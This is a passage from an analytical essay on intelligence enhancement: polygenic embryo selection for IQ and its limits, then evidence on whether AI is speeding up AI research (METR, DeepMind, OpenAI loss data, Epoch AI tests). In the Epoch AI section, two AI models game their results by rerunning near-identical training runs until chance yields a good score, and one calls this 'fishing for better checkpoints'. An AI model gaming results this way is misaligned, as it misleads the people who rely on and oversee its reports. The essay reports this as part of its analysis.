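|---|---|---|---|
| A real score in 2019 | 0.21 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Nucleus in 2026 | 0.44 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Herasight, corrected for noisy tests | 0.45 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| A perfect score | 0.71 | 8.7 | 11.5 |

Each extra embryo adds less than the one before. With 1,000 embryos, *e* is 3.24, so the gain is about twice that from ten. Karavani and colleagues estimate the ratio at 1.7, using an approximation that is slightly too low for large numbers of embryos.

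### How far to trust the companies' figures

Nobody has yet tested a group of children whose parents selected them as embryos for IQ. The companies instead compare the scores and test results of adult siblings, which is a reasonable substitute because embryos from the same couple are also siblings. The first children selected for IQ won't be old enough for reliable tests until the 2030s.

Part of the disagreement is about measurement. Herasight checked its score against a 13-question test that takes a few minutes. When the same person takes the test twice, the two results correlate at only about 0.6. Among siblings, the score predicted the raw results with an accuracy of 0.36, which would give a gain of 5.8 points from choosing among ten embryos. Herasight then adjusted for the test's unreliability to estimate how well the score predicts underlying ability. The adjustment is standard and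 probably fair, because a noisy test makes any predictor look worse than it is. But the company keeps the formula for the score secret, so outsiders can't recompute the score.

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critique by a geneticist, puts the ceiling for this kind of score at a gain of about 6 IQ points when choosing among ten embryos. It relies on a large study of siblings in which common genetic variants explained 14 percent of the variation in IQ. An earlier analysis, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, used an estimate of 33 percent and put the ceiling at 9 points. Estimates from siblings are more relevant here because they exclude differences in upbringing between families. However, the 14 percent comes from imperfect tests, and adjusting for that, as Herasight does, would raise the ceiling. The critic and the company therefore disagree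 less than they seem to. Nucleus's figure of 19 percent would be too high unless Nucleus made a similar adjustment or its score captured rarer variants.

In *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, Lin, Procopio and colleagues followed British children into early adulthood and found that scores lose more accuracy among siblings than Herasight reports. Companies could also be choosing their most flattering results.

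Even an accurate average is a poor predictor of how one child will turn out. Karavani and colleagues studied 28 large families with adult children to see what would have happened if the parents had selected for height. The child with the best score was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family's average in five others. Scores for height were much more accurate than those for IQ. Assuming a more accurate score for IQ than the one they had, they predicted that a child selected from ten embryos would have an IQ of about 106, with a 95 percent range of 88 to 125.

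So a company could be right about the average gain and still be unable to tell parents which embryo will become the most intelligent adult. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, objected to Nucleus Genomics' claims to predict this. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that Nucleus will appeal. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) reported in December 2026 that the company was still offering predictions of intelligence. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had said in December 2025 that clinics should not yet offer polygenic screening, and *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) describes a split among scientists.

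Parents will usually also care about more than IQ. If they give equal weight to four unrelated traits, the gain in each falls by half. *Questions and answers on our paper*, a plain-language companion to the 2019 study, warns that the genes for higher IQ overlap with those for anorexia and autism. The Astral Codex Ten essay replies that a slightly higher risk of anorexia would make few parents sorry to learn that their child was clever. This seems right if the added risk is small, but parents need to know how small it is.

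### Fairness and pressure on parents

Embryo selection changes which child is born, so strictly speaking it doesn't make anyone more intelligent. It requires IVF, which costs about $15,000 in the United States and involves weeks of hormones and two minor surgeries for the mother. For families already using IVF, which accounts for 2 to 3 percent of American births, genetic scores are a modest extra expense.

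Richer parents will have easier access to embryo selection, as they do to private tutors. Reading DNA has become far cheaper and may get cheaper still, but the price of IVF has hardly fallen in 25 years. Genetic scores also work best for people of European descent, because most of the DNA researchers have studied comes from them. In Herasight's tests, its cognitive score was about two thirds as predictive among African Americans as among people of European descent.

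In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) complains that screening companies push parents to help their children compete from the start of life. In *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, Martschenko and Trejo (2026) call for regulation and quote a co-founder of Genomic Prediction, who thought people would want a test that tripled their child's chance of getting into MIT. But MIT has a limited number of places, so if every applicant's parents selected embryos equally well, they would all have paid for IVF without improving anyone's chances. This argument is weaker where one person's ability benefits others, as when a better medical researcher finds a cure that everyone can use.

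### Iterated selection and gene editing

Selection could achieve much more if nobody had to wait for each generation to grow up. In *iterated embryo selection*, scientists would pick the best embryos, turn some of their cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and select again. A round might take months instead of 25 years. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos could add almost 65 IQ points, and ten rounds almost 130, again assuming a perfect genetic score for choosing embryos.

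Scientists have made eggs from mouse stem cells and produced live pups from them, but nobody can yet do the same safely in humans. The accuracy of the scores is as big a problem. Geneticists estimated the weights from people with ordinary combinations of variants, and after ten rounds the embryos would have combinations that no living person has. If some of the weights were wrong, each round would add to the error, and nobody would grow up between rounds to reveal it. An IQ of 230 also has no clear meaning, since the scale only compares people with one another.

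Animal breeders avoid much of this problem because they can check real animals as they go. Karavani and colleagues note that most of breeders' recent success with DNA-based selection comes from shorter generations, since they can judge a bull at birth. Selecting for growth and yield has also caused serious health problems in dairy cattle and broiler chickens.

Gene editing changes an embryo's DNA directly. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that researchers have edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. Editing one gene can prevent some diseases, but intelligence depends on thousands of variants. If 10,000 variants have equal effects, half of all copies are the helpful version, and heritability is one half, then changing one copy to the helpful version would add 0.15 IQ points. A gain of 15 points would take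 100 successful edits.

Scientists would also have to find the right variants to edit, because a variant in a polygenic score may have no effect itself and only sit near one that does. This hardly matters for selection, since an embryo usually inherits both, but editing the wrong one does nothing. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight said in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many places at once may be "quite a few years away". His company sells tests for embryo selection, the alternative to editing, but his estimate is consistent with the arithmetic.

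### Why evolution left the gains untaken

If a few hundred changes could make people much more intelligent, it is odd that natural selection didn't make them. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg advise asking why people haven't already evolved a proposed enhancement, and being suspicious of it if there is no good answer.

One possible answer is that conditions have changed. A brain that used more energy could have been fatal in a famine, but most people today can easily eat a little more. Larger heads made birth more dangerous before surgeons could perform caesareans. Another possible answer is that selection can work against traits that parents value, as it did against higher genetic scores for schooling in twentieth-century Iceland.

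Evolution is also slow and can't select for future benefits. When thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect, selection on any one of them is so weak that both versions of the DNA can persist for a very long time.

Choosing among ten embryos passes this test fairly easily. The couple could have conceived the same child naturally, so the result lies within the range of people who already exist. Ten rounds of iterated selection would go far outside that range, where a hidden trade-off is more likely to matter. Stimulants are a doubtful case because, although people can now get the extra energy, the brain may limit alertness for other reasons, such as the need for sleep.

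### More clever people and more people

A small change in the average can greatly change the number of people with exceptional ability. On a bell curve, about one person in 740 has an IQ above 145, which is three standard deviations above the average. If the average rose by one standard deviation and the spread stayed the same, about one in 44 would score above 145 on the same scale, roughly 17 times as many.

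Embryo selection as parents use it now falls far short of that. If 3 percent of a country's children gained 7 IQ points each, the national average would rise by 0.2 points, less than one year of the Flynn effect at its usual twentieth-century pace. The number of children above 145 would rise by about 10 percent, the same increase the country would get if its population grew by a tenth.

How much the 17-fold increase would matter depends on who makes discoveries. If most researchers need an IQ of about 115, the same rise would only triple the number of people who qualify. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) found evidence that ability still matters near the top. They followed 1,586 people who were in the top 1 percent for mathematical ability by age 13. Even at the same level of degree, those with higher early scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. But some of that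 advantage may have come from winning places in better laboratories, which not everyone can do at once.

People who become more able also need jobs, equipment and colleagues. In Joseph Henrich's model of craft skills, a society can lose techniques because too few people learn from one another, however talented they are. In the usual growth equation, a one-time improvement in everyone's mind speeds up discovery for a while, but growth then slows towards its old rate unless minds keep improving or the number of researchers grows faster.

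Yudkowsky made a similar distinction when he remarked that a generation with an average IQ of 140 would change society enormously but would not be an intelligence explosion. By today's standards, more than a third of that generation would score above 145, about 270 times the present share. Its members might cure diseases and reform governments, and they would surely get better at genetics. But they would still have to wait for their children to grow up and improve on their work.

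Hanson has broader doubts about whether intelligence can improve itself. In a 2011 post, "The Betterness Explosion", he imagined someone looking for a grand theory of "betterness" that would make everything better, including the search for the theory. He thinks a mind's power comes mostly from many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, so no single discovery will improve them all. The evidence for general intelligence counts somewhat against this view, but the uneven gains in twentieth-century test scores support it.

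Human self-improvement through embryo selection would be slow. If every couple in the world chose the best of ten embryos, and each generation gained 7 IQ points, the average IQ would reach 140 after six generations, or about 150 years.

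## Whether AI systems that help build their successors speed up progress

An AI company can change its training code, train a new model and put it to work within months, whereas a human generation takes about 25 years. Current models help write that code, so in AI research, unlike in human history, the results of thinking directly change the system that learns.

### Which steps AI now does

A large model begins with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Developers then train it further, partly by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards answers that work. Both stages need thousands of scarce chips, so researchers first test ideas in smaller experiments.

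AI now helps with most of the work of building new AI systems. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that AI helps design models, tune their settings, generate training data and find bugs. Coding has changed the most. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, AI wrote 25 percent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 percent by autumn 2025 and later 75 percent, though human developers still review it.

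The tasks AI models can complete are also getting longer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

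These figures measure what models can do, but we can't infer from them why the models improved, because more chips, bigger budgets, better human ideas and help from earlier models would all lengthen the time horizon. When a model fails half of its 27-hour tasks, someone also has to identify the failures.

### Two statements from Google DeepMind

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concluded that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

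AI could write most of Google's new code and still speed up a whole research project much less than it speeds up the coding, because the other work takes as long as before. If coding takes 40 percent of the time and AI makes it ten times as fast, coding falls to 4 percent of the original time while everything else still takes 60 percent, so the project goes only about 1.6 times as fast. If coding was only 20 percent of the work, the project goes about 1.2 times as fast, and waiting for chips could reduce that gain.

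Seven weeks after Argon's release, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He meant AI that helps scientists build its successors, and Faisal notes that he did not claim the process runs on its own.

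The two statements could both be true, since he was speaking later and about a whole series of models. But he gave no measurement. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, and they differed partly in how they traded speed against depth, so the number of releases is a poor guide to progress. The October finding deserves more weight for the period it covers. Neither source is neutral, because a company has some reason to sound cautious in a safety report and impressive in a newspaper interview.

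### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3.

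Much of the public evidence is a single index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

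The pace of progress can double for reasons other than AI helping to build AI. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes a similar index of public models, found that the best score rose steadily by 14 points a year from September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models came out. Models without this kind of training had been improving by only 6 points a year. So one change of method more than doubled the pace when AI wrote about a quarter of Google's new code. The pace then stayed much the same while that share tripled. Between August 2025 and June 2026, the best score rose from 150 to about 162.5, or roughly 15 points a year.

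*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. They tentatively attribute about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and think other factors mattered more in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI help alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the lower estimate, AI help alone would have made it about 1.3 times as fast.

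The 80 percent is a judgement that outsiders can't check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for the cause of the acceleration.

In August, Anthropic published a report that put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models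 were low, but that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Some outside researchers had expected a much smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz also points out that the acceleration is easy to miss in public models because the companies' strongest models are internal.

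### Faster researchers and faster research

Estimates of how much AI helps individual employees are usually higher than estimates for research as a whole. In spring 2026, Anthropic reported that AI made its staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, if so, the company should value its AI tools as much as having every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The writer thought this very unlikely.

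The amount of code people produce is an especially misleading measure. In a July note, METR (2026) suggests that AI may use more lines to do the same job, and that people now write low-value programs they would not have bothered with before. Some people may write these programs simply because they enjoy it.

Even real gains in researchers' productivity speed up overall progress by a smaller factor, because research needs chips as well as people. The same note includes a guess that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for overall progress to double. If every doubling of productivity has the same effect, each one makes progress about 47 percent faster, which is very close to the 48 percent implied by Yudkowsky's guess about researchers with faster brains. Both figures rest on guesses, but the one in METR's note came from someone looking at actual AI research.

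### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a measurement that companies normally keep secret. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the best way to follow AI progress is to track how well models predict text they have not seen. At each point in a document, a model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. If *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, then

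loss = average of −ln *p*

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. OpenAI calls the loss log-perplexity and measured it on a fixed sample of its own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists several values. The right-hand column below converts them back into typical probabilities, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the right continuation |
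|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The usual relationship between loss and computing power would have suggested a slowdown, because each further reduction takes a larger multiple of computing power.

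The timing counts against reading this as strong evidence of a loop. The models released around the turning point came from research done mostly in 2024 and 2025, and in March 2025 the best public models could handle software tasks of only about an hour. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more mundane explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, and drew on computing power it had previously been unable to use.

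The published numbers fit this account. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about as much as the slow trend line falls over the whole period from 2022 to early 2026. So there was probably little lasting improvement for much of the time after GPT-4, and part of the later drop was catching up. That doesn't rule out a large contribution from AI, particularly in the most recent models.

A fall in loss also doesn't show whether methods improved or more chips were used, since both reduce it. According to a comment reproduced in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. That would point towards better ideas, but people rather than AI systems may have come up with them.

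Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Pachocki thinks AI could bring many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. He has unusually good information, but the loss figures alone don't establish his forecast.

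### AI researchers working alone

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of AI research without human involvement. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had to invent a new way of training a model after pretraining, with 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. The standard was self-distillation policy optimisation, a method recently published by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper describing that method.

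Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but its version made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods over similar amounts of training time, the figure fell to 15 percent, and that remaining gain seemed to come from techniques Sol had already learned. In the full report, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5 at 2 percent.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A person would have to check everything such a model reported, which would offset some of the time saved.

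Coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle. The later models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human paper in training, but neither matched it. Astra did best of all by partly rebuilding the paper's method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments.

This is the cleanest of the comparisons, because chip time was fixed and no human colleagues could make up for a weak idea. But it covers only one invention, and the human method was a success picked from everything researchers had tried. No human teams were given the same budget and assignment, and many would presumably have failed too.

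Owen and Bye describe these results as preliminary. They say recent models score far better than models would have a year ago. Epoch AI plans to expand and repeat the test.

### What this adds to the argument from history

If METR is roughly right about Anthropic, Chollet's claim that brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI looks wrong. By that account, the company got more thinking done, and progress sped up by more than the growth in its computing power can explain. This moderately supports Yudkowsky's view that past growth is a poor guide to future growth once the thinking itself can change. The support would be stronger if Google had found the same thing.

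However, the extra thinking came in two forms that nobody has separated. A company can run thousands of copies of a model around the clock, which is like hiring more researchers, and it can also replace that model with a better one. Human history already shows that more researchers make more discoveries, but it offers no comparison that isolates what better minds add. An AI company could test this by giving many copies of an old model and fewer copies of a new one the same research problem, with each group getting the same computing power for thinking and the same for experiments.

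AI has also taken over this work gradually so far. It took over coding first, then parts of experiments, while people kept choosing the problems. Several companies advanced within months of one another. Those who see AI as a continuation of humanity's long self-improvement expected something like this. It does not match Yudkowsky's picture of one machine rewriting itself and pulling far ahead, although Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

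METR found that the speed of progress at Anthropic had doubled, but a single doubling can't show whether progress will level off or keep accelerating. If the next two generations of models raise the speed to 2.5 and then 2.75 times the original, each gain is half the one before, and the speed will level off at three times the original if that pattern continues. If they instead raise it to four and then eight times the original, each gain is larger than the last, and progress is accelerating.
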